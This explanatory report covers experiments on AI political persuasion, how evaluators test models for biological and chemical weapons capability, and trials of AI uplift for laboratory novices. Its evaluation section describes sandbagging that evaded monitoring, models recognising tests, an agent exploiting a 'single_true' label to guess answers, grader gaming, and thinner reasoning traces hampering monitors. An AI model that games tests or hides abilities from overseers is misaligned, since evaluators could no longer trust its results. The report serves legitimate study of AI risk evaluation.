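The count includes both true and false claims. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied accuracy in more depth in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a set of three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues and used an AI with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but accuracy fell as models made more factual claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

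To test whether lying makes a model more persuasive, the researchers told one large model to make facts up. It made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. They also did not find that false claims were associated with greater persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body where several of the researchers work, suggests that a model that keeps adding facts may run out of reliable ones and fall back on weaker material, which would make the errors a by-product of arguing at such length.

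Chatbots seem to favour this style even when nobody has asked them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, many of them about everyday requests for advice. In the conversations without instructions to persuade, it found an appeal to logic in 68.9% of the models' replies, compared with 22.6% of popular human replies to similar questions on Reddit. Human replies relied more on negative emotions and personal experience. Almost every reply was labelled as containing some persuasive technique, but this is less alarming given that the categories included ordinary encouragement and that one of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the labelling. The study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

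### Donations and lasting effects

In the fourth experiment, the human persuaders had a more familiar task, asking for donations to Save the Children. The canvassing firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Its 18 canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve in practice. The model persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors gave more. Participants also rated it higher on all seven fundraising techniques that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, although its instructions covered only one.

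The evidence that the AI did better than the canvassers is stronger than the evidence for how many times better it did. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, described the model as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers when he summarised the first version of the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 462*. In the current version, the ratio is more than three. The ratio is unstable because it divides by the canvassers' own effect, which was small and could be close to zero. In the first version, they raised donations by 6.4 pence per person compared with the control group, with an interval from about zero to 12.8 pence. The difference between the AI's effect and the canvassers' is a better guide, and in that version it was 10.8 pence out of a possible £1.

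All of these effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. At the 2026 follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, 1.9 points remained, about 15% of the AI models' original effect. The human persuaders' effects also faded substantially, and the researchers could no longer detect that either the AI or the canvassers had affected donations.

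The effects on people's opinions don't seem to fade at a constant rate. If 40% of an effect survived each month, about 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. The 15% that remained suggests that most of the effect disappears quickly while a small part lasts much longer. This is only a rough inference, since the two figures come from different models and issues, and the researchers had not planned the later follow-up in advance.

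Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but there is little evidence on this so far. In one online quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid humans at persuading people to choose both right and wrong answers, but its influence weakened over repeated interactions and the humans' did not, which may be because people learned when to discount what Claude said.

### Bigger models or better training?

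If persuasion depended mainly on general capability, large models should be much more persuasive than small ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2025 with models that differed more than ten-thousandfold in the computing power used to train them. Commercial models are hard to compare because each company has its own approach to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from text. So the researchers gave a range of open models the same basic training in conversation.

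Among these open models, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an extra 1.83 points of persuasion, compared with 1.59 across all the models. Among the commercial models alone, the gain was only 0.32 points, and the uncertainty interval included zero.

Two versions of GPT-4o show why size was a poor guide to how persuasive the commercial models were. The August 2024 version moved people's views by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. The two were probably the same size, so the difference must come from OpenAI's post-training. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 (10.5 points) and Grok-3 (9.1 points), which by outside estimates used about five and twelve times as much computing power as GPT-4o, respectively.

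The researchers also tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In the first, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The second used a reward model, a separate AI trained to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose one.

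| Change | Average gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.63 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

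The gain from the newer version of GPT-4o was larger than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Post-training didn't always have such a large effect. The reward model did little to make commercial models more persuasive, possibly because their replies were too similar for choosing between them to matter much.

Personal information helped surprisingly little, given the attention Salvi's debate study drew to it. The 2025 researchers tried three ways of tailoring arguments to the listener, and none added more than a point. Instructing a model to use well-known techniques from psychology also helped less than expected. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values, for example, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

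Other experiments gave different results on which training and instructions work. Dalmiere and colleagues trained a small model to write persuasive texts by showing it examples, and tested it on 835 Americans. The training raised its effect by 0.30 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. Further training to prefer winning arguments over losing ones added nothing. Imitation therefore helped in their experiment but not in the 2025 ones, perhaps because they compared the trained model with a starting model trained on conspiracy websites, which probably left more room for improvement. They also found that GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones. Their participants read texts instead of having conversations, and in the 2025 experiments a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short message from the same model.

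*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on seven leading models with 19,145 participants. Instructions to use information made some models more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT models less persuasive. A method that works on one company's model may therefore fail on another's, so it is risky to judge the limits of AI persuasion from a single model or prompt.

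### How much general capability does persuasion take?

Small models can be persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, moved people by about 6 points. With a reward model choosing its replies, it reached about 9 points and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For comparison, random laypeople in the 2026 experiments moved people by 4.7 points, and elite debaters by 8.3.

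On those numbers, a small model was already better than ordinary people and could reach the level of champion debaters with help. The comparison across the two studies is only rough, because the issues and conversation lengths differed. The help came from a reward model that was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 conversations with measured results, so a much more capable model was selecting the small model's output. The experiment shows that the model writing the words can be small, but not that a small model could have become an expert persuader by itself.

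Those 56,283 conversations may have mattered as much as the reward model's size. Most people trying to build a persuasive AI have plenty of text but no record of how far each conversation changed someone's opinion. The UK AI Security Institute does not let the researchers share most of their transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

The 2026 experiments on six models also suggest that a model can be persuasive without being among the most capable. Clark lists Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 as the strongest persuaders, followed by GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, then Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. GPT-4o, released in 2024, comes before Gemini and Grok even though it was well behind the newest of these models in general capability. Clark's company makes the Claude models, but a separate study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*,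 also found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

Claude models may do well partly because of their style. Of the five models that Poungpeth and colleagues compared, Claude Sonnet 4 relied most heavily on logic and evidence, the approach that did best in the 2025 experiments. If so, their advantage comes as much from how Anthropic trained them to write as from how intelligent they are.

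General capability still matters up to a point. A model has to follow a conversation, remember relevant facts and write clearly before it can persuade anyone in this way, and among the open models with identical training, the bigger ones were consistently more persuasive. But the gains are gradual. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a developer whose model matched the elite debaters would need nearly 800 times as much to equal the AI models' 4.6-point lead over them by increasing size alone. Getting there through better training and instructions would take much less.

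There may also be a limit to how persuasive any model can become. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best model, training and instructions they had tested would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 for the conditions in their experiments, and that nearly 30% of the claims would be inaccurate. A model that already makes 37 claims in a conversation would need to make 74 to get the same benefit as from an earlier doubling, and people can read only so much. According to some theories of communication, there are also firm psychological limits to how much anyone can be persuaded. The experiments have not yet shown where such a limit might be.

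### Outside the experiments

The participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, so the AI had a willing audience. In the 2025 experiments they could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven, which suggests they found the conversations interesting. This is weaker evidence that people outside a study would spend a quarter of an hour discussing a subject like pensions with a chatbot.

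Few people might agree to talk to the AI, which would limit its effect on average opinion. Suppose a campaign contacts a million people and 1% of them have a full conversation that moves them by 12.9 points. Average opinion across the million would shift by about 0.13 points, and if the effect fades as it did in the experiments, less than 0.02 points would remain several months later. Doubling the share of people who talk would help the campaign as much as doubling the AI's persuasiveness, and would probably be easier.

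Each participant also heard from only one persuader. In an election, the other side would also campaign, perhaps with its own AI, and the two campaigns' effects might largely cancel out. All the human persuaders were strangers, so the results don't show whether an AI could be more persuasive than a friend, a doctor or a trusted politician.

The experiments also held the humans back by not letting them paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, which the researchers did to keep out AI-written messages. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could deliver facts much faster. That speed might close part of the gap, since the number of facts seems to explain much of the AI's advantage.

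Speaking could help humans too, because they talk much faster than they type. Rapport may also matter more in a courtroom or on a doorstep than in a chat window. Earlier research found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, which gives this idea limited support. None of the experiments described here compared AI with expert humans in speech.

Other supposed obstacles to AI persuasion look weak. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Reaching people is also becoming easier. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and political campaigns and covert influence operations have reportedly begun using AI to hold text conversations with the public.

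## How do evaluators test for weapons-relevant ability?

Evaluators can't let a model help build a real weapon, so they test it on safer tasks and then judge how much the results reveal about its ability to help with weapons. The cheapest tests are written questions. The most realistic are trials in which people attempt harmless laboratory work, some with an AI model and some without.

### Knowledge questions

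The simplest tests check whether a model knows the relevant science. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public multiple-choice test, has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI developers' testing. They thought many of these questions resembled a science quiz. Models already scored so close to full marks that the test could no longer show much improvement.

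The online essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes another objection. After AI models scored among the top 1% of Biology Olympiad participants, critics replied that such tests only measured how well a model could repeat what anyone could look up.

SecureBio's World-Class Biology test largely avoids that problem by covering facts that only a handful of specialists know. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, scored 68% on it, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. A high score shows that a model can supply rare knowledge. But people who have all the facts can still fail in the laboratory, and the test doesn't show whether the model could explain why they failed.

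### Troubleshooting, and the Virology Capabilities Test

Troubleshooting tests describe a laboratory problem and ask for the cause or the solution. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) calls SecureBio's flagship project of 2025. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. They aimed for practical problems whose answers are not on the internet, and left out explicitly hazardous material.

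Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and then lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, because even four statements allow 16 combinations of true and false.

Thirty-six expert virologists also took the test, answering questions in their own specialities with access to the internet. Their average score was only 22.1%, partly because the marking was strict. An expert who judges each of six statements correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole question right only about 26% of the time, so people who know their subject well can still score around 22%.

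The expert average varies slightly with the set of questions. OpenAI uses 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another AI model, counts 279 in the full test, 172 of which require images. On the 107 text-only questions, the experts scored 21.1%. SecureBio now compares models with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

Ho and Berg's review indicates that the leading models had already outscored the experts by June 2025, though they were still far from full marks. Scores have risen since. SecureBio measured about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% was about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's score.

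In its December report on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio described the changes as mixed rather than a distinct step up. The model improved modestly on a test about human pathogens but did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology. It also scored about 61% on a revised version of the virology test that is harder to solve with shortcuts, which suggests its high score doesn't come from spotting patterns in the wording.

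A high score on the virology test shows that a model can diagnose a problem from a good description of it. The virologists who wrote the questions knew which details mattered, but a beginner may not notice an important detail or may leave it out when asking for help.

### Tasks on a computer

Multi-step computer tasks show whether a model can plan, use software and recover from its mistakes. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, an AI agent reads scientific papers describing a biological AI tool and has to rebuild the tool by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra's rebuilt tools achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance. SecureBio has also had models write code for a laboratory robot and use specialised software to design proteins.

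OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether the model can predict the results of laboratory experiments. The model received measurements for about half of 411 altered versions of a well-studied human protein and had to predict how the rest would behave. Nobody had published the measurements, so the model could not have memorised them. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.60 that OpenAI treats as a warning sign.

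Mistakes in the setup can also give away the answers. OpenAI retired another test in which a model saw five candidate proteins and had to work out which would bind to a target. Exactly one protein in each set did, but the model wasn't supposed to know that. Some intermediate versions of GPT-6 Astra worked it out from a label in the computer environment that contained "single_true". A model that knows there is only one correct answer can guess it a fifth of the time.

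Another retired test used a separate AI model to grade DNA designs. OpenAI worried that a more capable model might learn to copy the grader's mistakes, which would raise its score without improving the designs. OpenAI's newer tests therefore rely more on laboratory measurements.

Even a well-built computer task omits the slow feedback of real biology, where an experiment may also fail with no clear sign of why.

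### Simulated laboratories

Evaluators use simulated laboratories to test whether a model can choose the next experiment after seeing the result of the last. Examples include Sequitur Research's simulation of several weeks' work and the Vals Science Index, in which models interpret real biological data and run experiments to find out how a simulated system works. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score so far on that index, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

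Success in a simulation is better evidence of scientific judgement than a correct answer to a single question, because an early mistake affects every later step. But a simulation includes only the problems its designers thought to program, so a model might solve all of them and still be no help with a contaminated sample or a badly calibrated instrument.

### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, often over long conversations. They can follow up on a vague answer or try a different approach when the model gets stuck, which a fixed list of questions does not allow.

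SecureBio's experts in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use work, meaning research that could serve peaceful or harmful purposes. People still had to make up for its weaknesses in judgement and perspective.

Those findings depend on a few people's opinions, and there was no control group to show what the same experts could have done without the model. Only two specialists judged GPT-6.2 Astra's ideas for new threats. Red-teaming is good at finding abilities that nobody thought to test for, but it is a poor way to measure how much difference they make.

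### Controlled trials with people

Controlled trials that randomly assign access to an AI model measure uplift directly. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks these trials above every computer-based test and below only real incidents or near misses. But according to the paper, only one trial so far, run by Active Site, has been large enough to count.

Cost is the main reason there are so few trials with human participants. A trial with enough participants costs millions of dollars, and developers may release a new generation of models within months of its end. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that running it on a new model costs much less.

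A successful trial shows that AI helped those people with that task. Ho and Berg point out that the trial could still overstate the danger if the task was too easy, or if the organisers supplied a laboratory that an attacker would have had to find. It could also understate the danger, because a real attacker might be more determined than the participants and have much more time. And a trial that is too small may find no effect even if there is one.

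### Refusals, and models without safeguards

A model may refuse a question it could answer correctly, so evaluators have to decide how to score refusals. Suppose a model is given 100 questions, refuses 20 and gets 48 of the other 80 right. Counting refusals as wrong gives a score of 48%. SecureBio excludes refused questions, which gives 48 out of 80, or 60%. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate, which would be 68%.

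SecureBio's method gives a good estimate if the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered. The estimate could be misleading if the model refuses mainly the hardest questions. OpenAI's method avoids underestimating the model but can make it look more capable simply because it refuses more.

The choice can determine whether a model passes a threshold. OpenAI uses four troubleshooting tests to judge whether a model has reached the company's High level in biology, and compares each score with an expert standard. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra.

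| Test | Questions | Expert standard | Plain score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors added to published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in procedures that are not online | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit knowledge test, the model scores well below the expert standard if refusals count as mistakes and well above it if they count as correct. The percentages imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. Leaving those 16 out, as SecureBio would, gives 38 out of 44, or about 86%, which is also above the standard.

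The expert standards are also uncertain. For the unpublished procedures, OpenAI set the standard at the 80th percentile of just 12 scientists, so it depends heavily on the best two or three. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High, and said further laboratory trials might change that conclusion.

Evaluators can avoid much of this guesswork by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Developers usually block dangerous requests with separate programs called classifiers and also train the model itself to decline them. A "railfree" or "helpful-only" version has neither protection. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra three ways, with both protections off, with only the classifiers off, and with full protection.

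Testing without safeguards shows what someone could get from the model if the safeguards failed. SecureBio notes that users might get past the classifiers, and that developers may switch them off for approved researchers. But removing safeguards doesn't always improve a model's score. On the human protein test, a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra scored 0.35, below the ordinary version's 0.40.

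SecureBio tests safeguards separately from ability, using BioTIER, a set of safe, dual-use and high-risk requests. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe requests and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. A model that scores highly on ability can therefore withhold most of the dangerous help it could give the public.

### Why a low score is hard to interpret

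A model can't easily score highly on a well-made test without the ability it measures. The main exception is leakage, when the model has memorised answers that were in its training data. A low score has more possible explanations, so SecureBio and OpenAI generally treat scores as lower limits on what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute interprets its cybersecurity tests the same way, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

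A low score may reflect poor elicitation, meaning that the testers failed to draw out the model's best performance. Better instructions, extra software, more time or further training on biology can all raise a score. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after first getting access to the model. Someone determined to misuse a model could spend far longer learning how to get the most from it.

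A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, found references to being tested in 50.6% of samples of GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning at the model's highest reasoning setting. The tests covered deception and sabotage, so the rate may be different in biology. The figure also excludes cases where the model recognised the test but did not mention it in its reasoning.

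The most worrying explanation is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform, could do so in ways that evaded monitoring designed to catch it. This shows that the model can hide an ability, but not that it does so without instructions.

Evaluators can look for sandbagging by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra often wrote shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, with less of the evidence a monitor needs.

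The suspicion that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised its biology tests and underperformed is based on conflicting results. thezvi notes that Sequitur Research found large improvements over the previous model, while SecureBio found some gains and some losses. These results are a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of sandbagging, because the two organisations tested different skills, and a new model can easily improve at running a simulated laboratory without learning more molecular biology.

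SecureBio points out that a developer could also suppress a model's score on a dangerous-capability test, perhaps to avoid the safeguards that a high score would trigger, while the model's underlying ability kept growing. Independent testing reduces this risk only if the developer gives evaluators a version that shows the model's full ability.

Ho and Berg appear to draw the opposite conclusion from SecureBio about low scores, which they consider a good sign that a model adds little risk. They consider a high score "highly ambiguous". The two views are compatible because judging danger from a test takes two inferences, from the score to the ability and from the ability to the danger. A high score is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but much weaker evidence that the ability would help anyone make a weapon. A low score is reassuring if the testers got the model's best performance,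 since a model that can't solve the practice problem probably can't solve the real one.

SecureBio agrees that a low score can help rule out a risk if evaluators did a good job of eliciting the model's abilities. It also warns that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do far more harm than wrongly restricting a safe one. Evaluators therefore have reason to demand better evidence before trusting a low score than before acting on a high one.

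### How far are the tests from real weapons work?

Ho and Berg found that question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the other common benchmarks because it focuses on practical knowledge. They were less impressed by tests that add errors to published procedures, since an attacker could look up the correct version.

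Their main criticism was that written tests omit two of the biggest physical obstacles, manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. They didn't think either objection was decisive. Expert virologists don't seem to consider manual skill much more important than other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to suitable laboratories.

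Ho and Berg also complained that developers published too little about their methods. For example, Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those using only the internet scored 25%. The company set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, or 125%, but didn't explain how anyone could score more than 100%. Four of the eight developers, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had apparently published nothing about whether they tested for biological risks.

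They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely right to introduce stronger safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, because the tests didn't rule out that possibility. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that policymakers should not rely on or require assessments without sound theory or rigorous methods, and calls for studies with clear controls in realistic conditions.

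SecureBio replies that critics are demanding evidence nobody can afford to collect for every new model. It compares its tests to the cell experiments that drug companies run before trials on patients. The tests are less realistic than a trial but much cheaper, and evaluators can repeat them before each release.

It also proposes using the rare trials to improve the cheap tests. Researchers would record where participants failed and the AI model's output at that point, then write benchmark questions about the same problems. If higher scores on those questions correlated with greater success in the laboratory, evaluators could use the benchmark to estimate the uplift from the next model without running another trial.

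The reply is a good defence of running benchmarks, but it doesn't show what a score of 61% means for the chance of an attack. SecureBio acknowledges that the link between test scores and potential harm is poorly understood, and Mueller and Donoughe made studying it a priority for 2026. Until someone establishes that link, benchmarks are better for comparing models than for estimating how dangerous each one is.

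### Why some tests are secret

The most realistic tests are often the hardest to publish, because a question about a real obstacle to building a weapon can reveal how to overcome it. SecureBio says some biology tests may have to stay private for this reason, which would prevent most outside scientists from checking them. Showing the tests to trusted auditors solves part of the problem.

Tests of a model's ability to design nuclear weapons face a stricter legal barrier. The United States treats information about designing these weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it, unless the government declassifies it. Evaluators need an answer key to mark the model's answers, and an answer key on weapon design would be classified. So only people with security clearance can write or mark such a test, and the detailed results may be secret too.

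Some chemical tests have the same problem when their answers come from classified government research. There is also little public evidence on chemistry because OpenAI concentrates on biology, where it expects greater potential harm. It rates biology and chemistry together using its biological tests, so a High rating is weak evidence of a model's ability in chemistry.

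## How much do AI systems help non-experts with known biological threats?

AI models help non-experts a lot with written biology problems, but nobody has shown that they help much in a laboratory. Several trials have compared people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet. Most tested only written plans or computer tasks. The only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

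### Planning an attack on paper

The American research organisation RAND published one of the first trials in early 2024. Teams posing as malicious groups planned a hypothetical biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack.

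OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a trial of GPT-4 with 100 people working alone. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each half, 25 people had only the internet and 25 had both the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered five written questions about different stages of creating a known threat. A specialist marked the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

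GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. The experts had a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. The trial therefore can't show whether the experts gained more because they knew what to ask or because they met fewer refusals.

OpenAI described the result as a mild uplift at most and said that none of the differences was statistically significant. The lack of significance depended on a correction for making many comparisons at once. Under the usual 5% threshold, a comparison has a 5% chance of looking significant even when the AI makes no difference, so ten independent comparisons have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons,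 so each of the ten must meet a 0.5% threshold. This also makes it easier to miss a real effect. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. He said the correction for multiple comparisons is meant for researchers who test many things without a clear hypothesis, whereas this trial had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. He also noted that on each of the five questions, more experts with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10. He compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. On one question, four experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one without it.

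He was right about the correction, because people running a safety test should worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm, as OpenAI said in its report. His other arguments are weaker. The same people answered all five questions, so the results aren't independent the way coin tosses are. If the GPT-4 group happened to include slightly better biologists, it would tend to lead on every question. And even if GPT-4 made no difference, five successes would split at least four to one in favour of the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

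Neither test could show whether a gain of 0.88 points was dangerous, and OpenAI said it did not know how large a gain would have to be to be dangerous. OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. Since biological attacks are still rare, it suspected that laboratory access and expertise were bigger obstacles than information. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) thought both trials had too many limitations to be conclusive and would be more useful for designing better trials.

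Anthropic found a much larger difference in its 2025 planning trial for Claude Opus 4. People with the model scored 63% for their written plans to acquire a biological weapon, while those with only the internet scored 25%, a 2.53-fold difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stronger safeguards. The paper also criticises earlier uplift trials for having as few as eight to ten participants, so few that a couple of good planners could change the result.

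A plan can get most steps right and still fail at one, so a score of 63% does not mean a 63% chance of success. Anthropic said that even the best plan from an earlier trial, which used a weaker model, contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

### A trial in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit research group Active Site ran a trial to test whether AI's help with written tasks carried over to physical laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on a set of tasks. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological science. Previous public studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer.

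The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose supplies from a list that included things they didn't need. The staff who checked the samples did not know which group had produced them.

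Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group succeeded at this about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI seems to have helped people get started and make progress, even though it did not help more of them finish.

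### Why the result does not rule out uplift

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that so few people in its trial finished that luck could easily have decided which group did better. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been 7.8% and the AI would have appeared to help. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about as compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters as with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

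The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, far more than did. At the success rate they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an AI that doubled the odds of success. Doubling the odds would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 12%.

Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the combined results of all five tasks, accounting for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the main one because the researchers had not planned it in advance. But given the interval's upper limit, mid-2025 AI models probably did not make novices like these five or ten times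 as likely to succeed at a typical task.

A modest gain on each task might still add up over a long project. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, calculates that a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, has less than a 1% chance of success, and concludes that help with some of the steps will make little difference. But if AI helped with every step and multiplied each 50% chance by 1.42, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8% to about 9%.

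The trial shows no sign that gains build up in this way. The statistical model's estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32, slightly lower than for a typical single task. This may be because the same skilled people tend to succeed at every task, with or without AI.

### Why didn't the AI help more?

The result surprised people who had forecast it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that specialists and people with strong forecasting records expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the trial's core tasks.

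The obvious explanation for the shortfall is that participants lacked tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less likely to think it had helped them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

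But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND, found that the models were frequently wrong, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In its example, a mid-2025 model chose the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them. The original researchers had noticed the same problem. In the DNA task, the AI group asked for supplies sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the models' answers often "looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

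Such mistakes are hard for a beginner to catch. An expert might recognise an unsuitable material immediately, but a novice may not suspect a problem until the experiment fails, and may then blame their own technique.

A more accurate model might help novices if they failed because the model gave them bad advice, but it would not help much if they mainly lacked tacit knowledge of lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues show that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, with a newer model choosing the right DNA and the right method. This suggests that a new trial could find more uplift, but it can't show how much, because participants would still have to ask the right question and do the work properly.

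Other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that people rely too much on this barrier, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports their view. Its organisers expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. However, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks in eight weeks, even though they were given a laboratory and materials.

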